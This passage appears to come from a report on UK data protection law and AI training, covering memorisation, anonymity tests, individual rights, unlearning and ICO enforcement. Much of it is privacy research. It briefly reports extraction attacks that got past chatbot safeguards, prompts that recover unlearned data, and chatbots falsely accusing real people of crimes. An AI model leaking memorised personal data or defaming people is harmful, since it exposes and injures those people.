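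Some of that fall comes from changes to the indicators and the list of companies, so it does not show that developers withdrew a third of what they used to publish. The index also predates the ICO's announcement by ten months, and it measures what a specialist can find out. A company could gain points for a technical paper that Ruth will never read and none for a plainer privacy notice. The index is better evidence of whether developers disclose their sources at all than of whether they meet Article 14.

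IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image generator company Midjourney scored 14 each. IBM is a commercial company with trade secrets and lawyers, so its score makes it hard to believe that disclosure is impracticable. However, it sells mostly to businesses, which ask what a model was trained on before they buy, and it has less of a lead to protect than OpenAI or Google.

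## Testing whether a trained model contains personal data

After Tarnside deletes the pages it copied, its model's weights (parameters) may still contain Ruth's sentence about her illness and her street.

### What depends on the answer

If the weights contain personal data, keeping, sharing or selling the model counts as processing, and Tarnside needs a lawful basis for that as well as for training. It has to secure the model file as it would a customer database, and follow the rules on overseas transfers when it copies the model to a data centre in Texas. A company that buys a copy, or downloads one after an open release, may take on duties towards people it doesn't know about. A request to delete data could also apply to the model.

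If the weights contain no personal data, Tarnside can treat the file much like any other software. But the training set would still contain personal data, and a chatbot's answer about Ruth would still be personal data. A company that trained its model unlawfully has the most to gain, because under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), a breach during training shouldn't affect the later use of a model that is truly anonymous.

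### How a model memorises text

A model can learn to predict the next token in most text from patterns that many documents share. For example, it can learn that "sincerely" often follows "Yours" without memorising any particular letter. But no general pattern predicts a phone number or a password, so the model can get better at predicting those only by memorising them.

A fairly small increase in each token's probability can turn a sentence the model almost never produces into one it produces often. Suppose Ruth's sentence with the street in it is 20 tokens long, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5. It would then complete the sentence about once in a million attempts. If repeated copies of her post raised each probability to 0.95, it would do so 36% of the time.

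This helps explain the ICO's warning that extractable data may include email signatures, API keys and passwords. A person who posts to a public mailing list for ten years may leave the same signature under 2,000 messages. Software that removes duplicate pages won't remove the repeated signatures, because the messages above them differ. Keys and passwords are distinctive by design, and programmers sometimes publish them by accident in code that other people copy. A company's API key may not be personal data, but Poireault reports that the ICO is concerned that someone could use such details to break into systems and obtain further information.

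### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A model doesn't have room to memorise everything. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and estimated that each parameter can store about 3.6 bits. If that holds for larger models, a Tarnside model with 100 billion parameters could store 360 billion bits. Spread evenly over 5 trillion training tokens, that is about 11 bits for a post as long as Ruth's, but storing her exact words would take perhaps 400. So the model can't have memorised most posts. But it doesn't spread its capacity evenly, and it could hold 900 million posts like hers if it stored nothing else.

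*Hubble* (Johnny Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what determines which text a model memorises. The researchers trained pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair were the same except that one's training data also contained extra passages, including biographies, inserted a known number of times. Memorisation depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the whole training set, so a password that appeared once was safer among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Models also tended to forget passages that appeared only early in training. Both results are reassuring for Ruth, whose post appeared once among trillions of tokens.

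The risk that a model memorises a person's data also depends on other people's data. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues, 2025) found that adding some people's details to the training data could increase the memorisation of other people's details by up to 7.5 times. Removing details could also cause a model to memorise others that it hadn't memorised before. A developer therefore can't assume that an earlier test result still holds after it retrains a model on changed data.

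The largest measurements are of books, which are easier to check than private posts. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined models whose weights are public, and counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model would reproduce it exactly at least half the time when completing the text. By that measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. The threshold is demanding because the model has to give each token a probability of nearly 99% on average.

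Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tested commercial chatbots, which have safeguards against this, in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered about 77% of the same Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without having to get around any refusals. They recovered about 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting past its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. Newer models, which may give different results, had replaced all four by October 2026. The study still shows that a chatbot's refusal to recite a text is poor evidence that the text isn't in the weights.

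Thousands of websites quote Harry Potter, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model memorises less widely quoted text, such as a gardening post. Google came closer to measuring this when it tested its Gemma 3 models in 2025. It sampled their training data, looked for passages that the models reproduced exactly or nearly so, and ran software over those passages to detect personal information. The software found none, and Google described the rate as below its detection thresholds, not as zero. The test would have missed facts about people that a model had learned and stated in different words.

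### The ICO's position

The October 2026 report sets out a position on whether foundation models may contain personal data, according to DIGIT and Stan, but neither describes the position or mentions a test.

Given its earlier statements, the ICO is unlikely to conclude that trained models never contain personal data. In December 2024 it told developers not to treat their models as anonymous unless they could demonstrate that individuals cannot be identified, Osborne Clarke reports. It also wanted developers to design systems that let them find a particular person's data at every stage, including within the model, which implies that a model can contain such data. Jameson finds the ICO and the EDPB broadly aligned, so their views on models are probably close.

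The ICO also has a general test for anonymity, in guidance it completed in 2025. The test is whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone. This intruder is a reasonably competent person who wants to succeed and has ordinary resources such as the internet, but no specialist hacking skills. For a chatbot, that might be a suspicious ex-partner with an account and a couple of days to spare. It is less clear how the test applies to methods that took experts months to invent, since ordinary people can use them once someone explains them online.

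### The EDPB and Hamburg

The EDPB says regulators should judge models case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of a user obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* notes that the EDPB's opinion builds on older EU guidance, under which data is anonymous if nobody can single a person out, link records about them or infer facts about them.

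No leading chatbot could pass this test if it were applied literally. Any of them can state a prime minister's date of birth without searching the web, and that date is personal data from the training set. The opinion is therefore most useful to developers of narrow models, such as one that predicts electricity demand. For a general-purpose model, it is more useful to ask whose data it contains besides that of public figures, and how easily someone could extract it.

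Hamburg's data protection regulator took the opposite view in a discussion paper in July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one doesn't count as processing personal data, and people's rights apply to the model's inputs and outputs. It said that software breaks a name into fragments and the weights record only statistical relationships between fragments. It also argued that an output matching a real person may be a coincidence, and that extracting training data takes so much effort that nobody is reasonably likely to do it.

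The point about fragments would apply equally to a compressed patient database, which contains no readable names but which nobody would call anonymous. Coincidence can explain a plausible email address, but not a 50-token passage that a model reproduces half the time. The argument about effort was the best one in 2024 and may still be right for someone like Ruth, but it looks much weaker as a general rule now that Ahmed and colleagues have shown how readily some chatbots reproduce a book. Hamburg is probably right about most of the people in a training set, but that isn't enough to support a rule covering every model.

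### Later rulings

An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. In a case about that transfer, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that such data can be personal for an agency that holds the key to the codes but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone.

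Suppose Tarnside's model has memorised the version of Ruth's post with stand-ins for her name and street. If Tarnside still has a copy of the original page, it could match the memorised text to it, so the weights may contain personal data when Tarnside holds them but not when a customer does. If the memorised text includes a full name and address, the ruling makes no difference, because anyone can tell who the text is about. Like other recent EU rulings, this one doesn't bind British courts.

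A 2026 Court of Appeal judgment limits how far a British developer could benefit from this reasoning. Hackers had taken card numbers, mostly without names, from DSG Retail, the company behind Currys. The court held that a company must secure data that is personal in its own hands, even if the thief couldn't identify anyone. By the same logic, Tarnside couldn't excuse a leak of Ruth's post by saying strangers wouldn't recognise her.

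Two copyright rulings from November 2025 are relevant to whether a model's weights can contain training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine songs, because simple prompts produced them. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model didn't store them. Neither court was applying data protection law. The outcomes are easier to reconcile given that the Munich court had evidence of memorised lyrics, while the London court proceeded on the basis that the model held no copies.

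### One reply in ten million

If one in every 10 million of a chatbot's replies revealed personal data from its training set, a billion replies a day would produce 100 disclosures a day, or 36,500 a year. ChatGPT users were already sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025.

Neither the EDPB nor the ICO has set a number for what counts as insignificant, and the same rate can sound trivial or serious depending on how a developer presents it. A single reply has a 99.99999% chance of disclosing no personal data. If all 36,500 disclosures a year concerned the 30 million people in Britain whose data Tarnside holds, the average risk would be about 1 in 800 per person each year. The disclosures would cluster on people whose details appear often, so a few people would face a high risk and most would face almost none. A developer should therefore report the rate per reply, the expected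 number per day and the number of different people affected.

Such a rate is also easy to miss. If Tarnside checks a million replies, it has about a 90% chance of finding no disclosures, even though the true rate would produce 100 a day. A simple statistical rule is that after *n* trials with no events, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A million clean replies therefore rule out only rates above 3 in a million, so there could still be up to 3,000 disclosures a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10 million, Tarnside needs 30 million clean replies.

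That is affordable, since 30 million replies of 500 tokens each would cost £15,000 at an illustrative price of £1 per million tokens. Software would have to screen the replies first, and if it wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff would have to check 3,000 false alarms by hand. If the software catches only 90% of real disclosures, Tarnside needs about 33 million replies for the same confidence.

### Planning and recording the test

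Those 30 million replies should answer questions like the ones customers ask. They measure accidental disclosure, so Tarnside also needs to test what a determined person could extract. IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models* advises companies to establish a procedure for assessing anonymity and to document the likelihood of extraction. Tarnside's record might look like this, if it sets the limits before anyone sees a result.

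| Item | Tarnside's entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System | "The bare model with web search and output filters off, then the public chatbot with both on." | Filters can hide what the weights contain, and a search result doesn't come from the weights. |
| What counts | "Any true detail about an identifiable living person that the question did not supply, in any wording. We count public figures separately, and also passwords and keys." | Exact matching misses a fact that the model rephrases. |
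| Sample | "250,000 random pages with personal data, plus 5,000 passages that appear more than 100 times." | Random pages show the typical risk, and repeated passages show the worst. |
| Controls | "900 invented people whose details we put into the training data 1, 10 or 100 times, and 300 whose details we left out." | The 300 show how often the model guesses correctly. The 900 show whether the test can detect memorisation. |
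| Attempts | "300 for each passage." | One attempt misses most of what a patient person would find. |
| Limits | "Fewer than one disclosure about a private person in 10 million ordinary replies. No working password or key." | A developer that chooses its limit afterwards can always pass. |
| Repeat | "After every round of fine-tuning and every change to the training data." | Later training can change what a model reveals. |

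The entry on what counts as personal data matters because many detection tools look only for obvious identifiers. In its 2024 consultation response, the ICO reminded developers that "personally identifiable information", the American term for such identifiers, isn't legally the same as personal data, as A&O Shearman notes. A tool that searches for phone numbers and email addresses would not flag a reply that named Ruth's street and her illness.

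Whether a test finds memorised text can depend on the number of attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of completing a passage each time, one attempt will probably find nothing, but 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and 300 have a 95% chance. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Jamie Hayes and colleagues, 2025) proposes that testers report both the number of attempts and the chance of success, because a single yes or no understates memorisation. A developer can often calculate that chance without repeated attempts, by multiplying the probabilities its model assigns to each successive word or part of a word in the passage. Outsiders can do the same if the model's weights are public, but with most commercial chatbots they can only send questions and count how often the passage appears.

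An outsider reading the record should look first at the results for the invented people. If the test can't find someone whose details Tarnside planted 100 times, it is a weak test, and its failure to find real people's data is very little evidence that the model contains none.

### What a null result can prove

One confirmed disclosure of memorised text proves that a model contains personal data, but clean results, however many, can only limit how much it is likely to contain. Tarnside trained its model on 850 million pages with personal data. If it tests 1,000 of them at random and finds none memorised, it can be 95% confident that the model has memorised less than 0.3% of the total, which could still be as many as 2.5 million pages. A clean result on the planned 250,000 pages would lower that limit to about 10,000.

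Even that ceiling applies only to the methods Tarnside tried. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues used a method that OpenAI's own testing had evidently not covered to recover training data from ChatGPT, including a real person's email signature. Any report of a null result should therefore include the test date and the kinds of attack covered, and the developer should test again when researchers publish a new kind.

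A developer need not rely entirely on null results if it trains the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of training text can influence the model, mainly by capping each piece's effect and adding random noise. Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. Its privacy guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, longer than Ruth's post, and holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee is weaker for text that appears in many sequences, so it protects a single forum post much better than a signature at the bottom of 2,000 emails.

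The method reduces a model's performance. Google found that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The ICO, as quoted by Privacy Laws & Business, expects improving privacy technology to bring stronger protection "while maintaining the utility and performance of AI systems". Google's results suggest that was still some way off in 2025, and a developer could reasonably tell the ICO that it can't yet build a competitive chatbot with this method. The developer would find it harder to justify skipping the method when fine-tuning a model on a few thousand customers' conversations, because that training is much cheaper and each person's words make up a larger share of the data.

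## Answering requests to see, object to or delete data

Suppose Ruth types the gardening forum's address into Tarnside's search box and learns that the company's crawler copied the site. On 2 November 2026 she emails Tarnside, asks what it holds about her, objects to its use of her post and asks it to delete everything. She doesn't have to use the company's form or cite any law. She is exercising three separate rights, and Tarnside may be able to refuse one request while having to grant another.

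| Right | What a person can require | Main grounds for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A copy of the data, its source, the purposes and the recipients | Finding it would take more than a reasonable and proportionate search, or the copy would expose somebody else |
| Objection | An end to a use that rests on legitimate interests | The developer has compelling grounds that override the person's interests |
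| Correction | Accurate data in place of inaccurate data | The data is accurate |
| Erasure | Deletion | Overriding grounds remain, or deletion would seriously impair research or infringe free expression |

Tarnside can also refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, such as the tenth identical email in a month.

### Identifying the person

Tarnside first has to connect an email from a stranger with a post signed "Ruth". Article 11 of the UK GDPR excuses a controller from granting access, correction or erasure if it can show that it can't identify the person. In 2024 Cripps predicted that developers would most likely rely on this to refuse access requests. The ICO's December 2024 position, *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, reports that trade bodies went further, arguing that data in a model isn't personal data if the developer can't tell whom it relates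 to. That can't be right as a general rule, because Ruth's neighbour could recognise her even if Tarnside couldn't.

The ICO replied that developers must not use Article 11 to avoid their obligations. They have to assess each case, tell the person if they can't identify her, and offer easy ways to supply more information. The thread's address and Ruth's username would be enough to find her post. To prove she wrote it, she could add a code from Tarnside to her forum profile, much as website owners add a code to a site to prove they control it.

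How much proof Tarnside needs should depend on the request. Sending a copy of the post to somebody pretending to be Ruth may reveal her illness, while deleting it because of a false objection loses Tarnside only one page out of billions. A developer that demands a passport scan for both kinds of request is collecting more personal data than it needs.

### The deadline

Tarnside has until 2 December to reply. It can take two further months, until 2 February 2027, if Ruth's requests are complex or she has made many of them, but it has to tell her within the first month. It can't extend the deadline because other people have also sent requests. If 30,000 people wrote in the same month and each request took 20 minutes, Tarnside would need 10,000 hours of work, or more than 60 full-time staff, to answer them all on time.

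The month starts later if Tarnside reasonably doubts who Ruth is and asks for proof. For an access request, the month also pauses while Tarnside waits for clarification it reasonably needs. A developer that sends everyone the same list of questions would be abusing this rule.

Chatbots have made requests easier to write, so developers should probably expect to receive more. The ICO's *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), published on 11 November, applies the existing rules to AI-generated requests, including the rules on complexity, clarification and the extent of the search.

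### Searching the training data

A training set can be searched quickly if the developer has built an index in advance. OLMoTrace, a tool that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released in 2025, uses such an index to match a chatbot's answer to passages in 4.6 trillion tokens of training text within seconds. Searching is therefore less difficult than developers implied when they told the ICO that it is hard to act on people's rights once data is in a training set. A developer without an index may find each search expensive, but it chose not to build one, and the law requires controllers to design their systems with people's rights in mind.

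Tarnside should look up the page's address, then search for distinctive phrases from the post to find copies on other sites. It should also check the data it used for fine-tuning and safety tests.

Searching for a name alone works much less well. Suppose Ruth's full name appears on 2,000 pages, 30 of which are about her and the rest about people who share it. If Tarnside sent her all 2,000, it would reveal information about the other people, and if it deleted them all, it would remove pages nobody had asked it to remove. Tarnside could show her the site names and let her pick the ones she recognises.

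The search also has to cover the model if it contains personal data. Tarnside can give the model the start of Ruth's post and calculate how likely it is to continue with her words, as in its memorisation test. Her post appeared once, so the model probably can't reproduce it.

### The decision and the reply

Ruth's objection must be based on her particular situation, and a post that links her street with her illness gives her good grounds. Tarnside must then stop using the post unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests.

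Under the necessity test, Tarnside could defend using forums as a category because it couldn't judge necessity one page at a time. But an objection concerns one person, and removing one post changes no test score, so it's hard to see what compelling reason Tarnside could have for keeping Ruth's. It also couldn't easily argue that too many people might object. When Bisnode emailed sole traders in Poland, about 13% objected. Removing 13% of Tarnside's 850 million pages with personal data would cut about 110 million pages, or just over 2% of its training set.

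Tarnside has a better argument about the model it has already trained. The ICO accepts that the right to erasure doesn't apply where a company has an overriding legitimate interest in continuing to use the data. A company that would have to spend £300 million on retraining to remove one unmemorised post could make that case. But the exception doesn't help a company that used the data unlawfully from the start, because unlawful use is a separate ground for erasure. If Tarnside had no Article 9 condition for using Ruth's mention of multiple sclerosis, she could rely on that ground.

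Tarnside should send Ruth her copy before it deletes the page. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it is an offence to destroy data in order to avoid disclosing it to someone entitled to it. A useful reply might read:

"We found your post and one copy on another site, and have attached both. We have deleted them from our training data and blocked them from future collection. We trained our current model on a version of the post with your name and street replaced. It did not reproduce the post in 300 attempts. We have not removed the post's influence from the model, because we know of no reliable way to do so. You can complain to us or to the ICO."

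Companies often prefer to write that they "do not use personal data to identify individuals", which may be true but doesn't answer any of Ruth's requests. If she complains to Tarnside about its reply, it has to acknowledge the complaint within 30 days.

### What the ICO found in 2024 and expects now

The ICO's consultation on individual rights drew 28 responses, 11 of them from the creative industries. Developers and industry groups mostly argued that retraining was impractical and that developers should handle correction and erasure with output filters. One large developer wanted the companies that deploy models to take most of the responsibility for people's rights. Civil society groups replied that models are unlawful if their developers can't uphold these rights, and that those developers must retrain them on compliant data.

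The industry gave the ICO no "clear and verifiable evidence" of practical measures that would let people exercise their rights. The ICO was increasingly concerned that many organisations couldn't respond effectively to requests, particularly about scraped data, and warned that their processing might be unlawful as a result. It told them to have ways to handle requests about the training data and, if the model contains personal data, about the model itself. Where a developer and a deployer are joint controllers, they have to decide which of them is better placed to respond.

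The ICO said that filters "may not be sufficient" because the data stays in the model. So a filter alone doesn't satisfy an erasure request if the model has memorised the person's data and no exception applies. "May not" allows for cases where a filter is enough, such as when the developer has overriding grounds for keeping the model and uses the filter to reduce the remaining harm.

According to Poireault, the ICO was still demanding in October 2026, among other things, that developers enable people to exercise their rights. A developer that answers every request with a filter would be relying on the argument the ICO doubted in 2024.

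### Objecting before and after training

The simplest remedy is to remove a person's data before the next training run. Tarnside deletes the page and keeps its address on a block list so that the crawler doesn't collect it again. Addresses change and other sites repost threads, so Tarnside should also keep a fingerprint of the text, a set of short codes calculated from overlapping runs of words. It can then recognise a copy without keeping Ruth's words.

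This remedy works well only if people object before their data is used for training. LinkedIn resumed training on UK members' data in November 2025 and gave them an opt-out setting, but told them that opting out wouldn't affect training that had already taken place.

| | Ruth objects before training | Ruth objects after training |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Tarnside removes the post | Tarnside removes the post |
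| Current model | It never trains on the post | It keeps whatever it learned from the post |
| Next model | It doesn't train on the post | It doesn't train on the post if Tarnside trains from scratch |
| Cost to Tarnside | A search and a deletion | The same, plus tests and perhaps a filter |
| If Tarnside publishes the model | Copies are unaffected by the post | Tarnside can't change copies that others have downloaded |

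For most people, the date of the next training run matters more than the last row of an objection log, but developers rarely publish that date. If Tarnside starts training on 15 November, the model could train on Ruth's post while Tarnside still has more than two weeks to reply to her email. She can prevent this by also asking Tarnside to restrict its use of the post while it decides. Article 18 gives this right to people who object, but most people have never heard of it, so a good objection form would apply the restriction automatically.

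Releasing a new model doesn't necessarily remove old data. Developers often make several products by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model, and all of them inherit what it learned. Tarnside should therefore tell Ruth when it expects to stop using the pre-trained model, not just when it expects to release its next chatbot.

### Blocking outputs about a person

A developer can block outputs by using software that checks the user's question or the chatbot's answer and stops anything that matches a rule. It can do this within hours, at little cost and without changing the model. That speed is valuable to someone whose home address a chatbot is giving out.

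A rule broad enough to work usually blocks too much. In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-reply when it was about to write certain names. One was that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery. The block also stopped ChatGPT from discussing anyone else called Brian Hood. A narrower rule, such as blocking Ruth's name only when it appears with her street, would miss an answer that described her as the woman with multiple sclerosis on that street.

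Civil society groups also told the ICO that users can easily get around filters with carefully worded prompts. And to block a name, the developer has to keep a list of people who asked for privacy, and a leak of that list would be embarrassing.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen particular data. In the simplest version, the developer reverses the usual training on the text it wants the model to forget. Software adjusts the parameters to raise the penalty on that text while keeping the penalty low on other text:

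minimise (penalty on text to keep) − λ × (penalty on text to forget)

The number λ sets how strongly the software pushes the model to forget the text. If λ is too small, the model retains the text, and if it is too large, the model starts to lose other abilities. Later methods limit this damage by changing only some parameters or by training the model to give a harmless answer instead. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, found that most methods trade off practicality, completeness and robustness, and described current solutions as immature.

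Researchers often test these methods with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. As *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) explains, they fine-tune a model on the whole set, make it unlearn some of the authors, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those authors. A method passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two models' answers. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) objects that this shows only that the model has stopped giving the information in response to the test's questions, so someone who asks in another way may still get it.

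Other recent work supports the objection. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that supposedly forgotten information can be recovered from the scores a model gives to each possible next token, without training the model further or examining its internal workings. For example, a model might stop writing someone's phone number but still score the right digits above the alternatives. Most commercial chatbots don't show users all these scores, so the result is most worrying for models that anyone can download. But prompts alone may be enough to make a chatbot reveal the information. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that standard tests ask straightforward questions, and that a model may pass them but still reveal the information to someone who rephrases the question or asks it to play a role.

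Forgotten facts can also come back by accident. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tuned a method designed to resist this so that the model forgot as much as possible. Further training on harmless questions and answers that didn't include the forgotten facts still raised the model's accuracy on those facts to 58%. The paper proposes a more durable method, JensUn. Even retraining a JensUn model on some of the forgotten facts recovered little beyond those the researchers had supplied. Compression causes a similar problem. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after their parameters were rounded to four bits each, a common way of making models cheaper to run. Unlearning had changed many parameters so slightly that the rounding undid the change.

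A developer that relies on unlearning should therefore test the version it releases, after any compression and further training, and have people try to extract the data from it. Even then, unlearning suits some requests better than others. It might help a man whose email signature the model has memorised from 2,000 messages, because the developer can measure whether he is better protected afterwards. Tarnside's model already can't reproduce Ruth's post, so there would be no improvement to measure, and unlearning could still damage what the model has learned about gardening with a disability.

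### Retraining

Retraining from scratch without the data is the only remedy certain to remove its influence. *Unlearning What Matters* calls this the gold standard but says it takes too much computation to be practical for modern language models. Retraining costs Tarnside £300 million each time, so it can't retrain for every request. It can apply the requests together the next time it trains from scratch, which adds almost no cost but may leave people waiting a year or more.

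In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper arrangement, in which a developer divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If Tarnside used 100 parts, it could remove Ruth's post by retraining one model for about £3 million. But 100 requests scattered at random across the data would require retraining about 63 models, and 1,000 would require retraining practically all of them. Each model would also learn from only 1% of the text, so together they would probably perform much worse than a single large model.

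The ICO accepts that removing a person from an already trained model remains an unresolved problem. Its October report, as quoted by Privacy Laws & Business, describes the problem more broadly, as technical challenges in complying with the law and with data protection by design. In 2024, however, the ICO demanded a mechanism that covers the model. The two positions are compatible if a developer must do everything it reliably can, including deletion and testing, and admit what it can't do. They are harder to reconcile when someone's memorised address stays in a model that is still in use, because the law has no general exception for rights that are technically difficult to honour.

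### False statements about real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. But it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town (Euronews, 2025).

Deleting training data may not help in a case like this, because there may be no page that makes the accusation. The model produced a likely-sounding sequence of words about a man it had little information on. The right to correction fits better. It is also stronger than the right to erasure in one respect, because the ICO says a developer's overriding interests don't defeat it if the person has evidence that the data is wrong. It's less clear what a developer has to correct when no stored record contains the error.

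In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb helped Holmen complain to Norway's data protection regulator. Noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model, Dawn reports. By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story, because OpenAI had updated it to search the web when asked about a person. Noyb suspected that the data behind the false answer was still in the model, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

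Noyb had complained earlier, in 2024, about a wrong date of birth. According to heise online, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts. No regulator appears to have published a decision on either complaint, so the complaints haven't settled whether blocking prompts is an adequate correction.

People who have sued over chatbots' false statements have had mixed results. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that the chatbot makes mistakes, and the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. Meta settled a claim by the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025, after its chatbot falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. Both were American defamation cases, and a warning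 wouldn't necessarily satisfy the UK GDPR's accuracy principle.

Web search is probably a better remedy for false statements than for memorised data, because the harm from a false statement comes from the chatbot's answer, which a good source can correct. It works only when the chatbot searches and finds a reliable source. A company using the same model without search could still get the old story about Holmen, and he would have no way of knowing.

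## Choosing between supervision and enforcement

If Tarnside refuses to delete Ruth's post, she can complain to the ICO. The ICO has to look into her complaint as far as is appropriate and tell her the outcome, but it doesn't have to decide whether Tarnside broke the law. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 2023, when Ben Delo tried to make the ICO go further with his complaint about a payments company. Ruth therefore can't force the ICO to use its powers. It may send Tarnside a letter, issue an order, impose a fine or do nothing.

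### The ICO's powers

The ICO's mildest option is advice. In December 2024, Almond told the industry to be more open about training data, without naming a company or ordering anything. Supervision goes further because the ICO reads one company's documents and asks that company to make changes. For stronger action, the ICO mostly relies on formal notices under the Data Protection Act 2018.

| Step | What the ICO does | What binds the company | If the company doesn't comply |
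|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Publishes guidance or answers questions | Only the law itself | The ICO can take a stronger step |
| Supervision | Reviews documents and accepts promises | Only the law itself | The ICO can take a stronger step |
| Information notice | Demands information or documents | The notice | A court order or a fine. A knowingly false answer is a crime |
| Assessment notice | Inspects records, systems and premises | The notice | A fine |
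| Reprimand | States formally that the company broke the law | Only the law itself | The ICO can take a stronger step |
| Enforcement notice | Orders the company to do something or stop doing it | The notice | A fine |
| Penalty notice | Fines the company | The notice | The ICO can recover the money through the courts |

A company can appeal to a tribunal against a notice, and usually doesn't have to comply with an information or enforcement notice until the appeal is over. In urgent cases the ICO can demand compliance sooner.

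The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, so the percentage applies once turnover passes £437.5 million. If Tarnside turns over £2 billion a year, the ICO could fine it up to £80 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so its limit would be about $6.6 billion. For some breaches, such as failing to carry out an impact assessment, the limit is £8.7 million or 2%.

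The ICO's actual fines have been far smaller. In 2019 it proposed to fine British Airways £183 million after hackers took customers' details. In 2020 it fined the airline £20 million, which was still its largest data protection fine at the end of 2025.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO three new powers that are useful for investigating AI companies. The ICO can now use an information notice to demand particular documents. It can use an assessment notice to make a company commission and pay for a report by an ICO-approved expert. When it suspects a breach, it can also require current or former staff to attend an interview.

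The power to require a report may be the most useful. An outside laboratory could run the memorisation test that Tarnside planned, with its 30 million replies and invented people. The ICO probably couldn't run it with its own staff. Interviews would let the ICO ask the engineer who wrote a filter what it misses, instead of relying on a lawyer's description.

### When a company breaks a promise

The ten developers' promises have no legal force of their own, but breaking one could make a later fine larger. When the ICO decides whether and how much to fine a company, the 2018 Act requires it to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, and how far the company cooperated.

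Suppose the ICO told Tarnside in 2025 that its legitimate interests assessment ignored children, and Tarnside promised to fix this by June 2026 but didn't. If the omission breaks the law, Tarnside can't claim that it didn't know. But the ICO may have asked for more than the law requires, and then breaking the promise would only embarrass Tarnside. The ICO would still have to investigate which was true before it could act.

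Some promises are too vague for anyone to tell whether the company has broken them. When Meta launched its Muse assistant in Britain in November 2026, it agreed to a "voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme", according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). OpenAI agreed to a similar scheme eight days later. KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* points out that neither announcement gives a start date, a reporting schedule or a list of what would count as a problem.

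### Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta

The ICO has had its quickest results from informal pressure. In January 2026 it described changes at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and said some of the changes "stop data processing until organisations can meet their legal obligations".

The Microsoft product was probably Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots every few seconds so that users can search them later. The ICO said in May 2024 that it was asking Microsoft about the safeguards. In June, Microsoft postponed Recall, made it optional and strengthened its security. Security researchers had also publicly criticised the design, so the ICO deserves only part of the credit.

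In the same month, Meta paused its plan to train on British adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts after the ICO asked it to. Meta announced in September that it would go ahead, with a simpler objection form and more time to object. The ICO said it had not approved the training and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied. LinkedIn's suspension lasted longer, about 14 months, but the company also went on to train on members' data.

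Whether these count as successes depends on what was wrong. If the main problem was that people didn't know about the training or couldn't easily object, the pauses gave the companies time to fix it. But if legitimate interests couldn't justify the training at all, a better objection form wouldn't have made it lawful. The ICO didn't publish a decision on that question.

The ICO also had an advantage over Microsoft and Meta because both companies were waiting to launch something and delay hurt them. It doesn't have that advantage over a developer that has already scraped the web. Tarnside copied Ruth's post years ago and has finished training on it, so the ICO could only pause the next model.

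### The Snap case

In 2023 Snap added My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to its messaging app Snapchat, which many teenagers use. The ICO began investigating that June because it was concerned that Snap hadn't properly assessed the risks, particularly to children aged 13 to 17. That October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, a formal warning that it might order Snap to stop offering My AI in Britain until the company had adequately assessed the risks.

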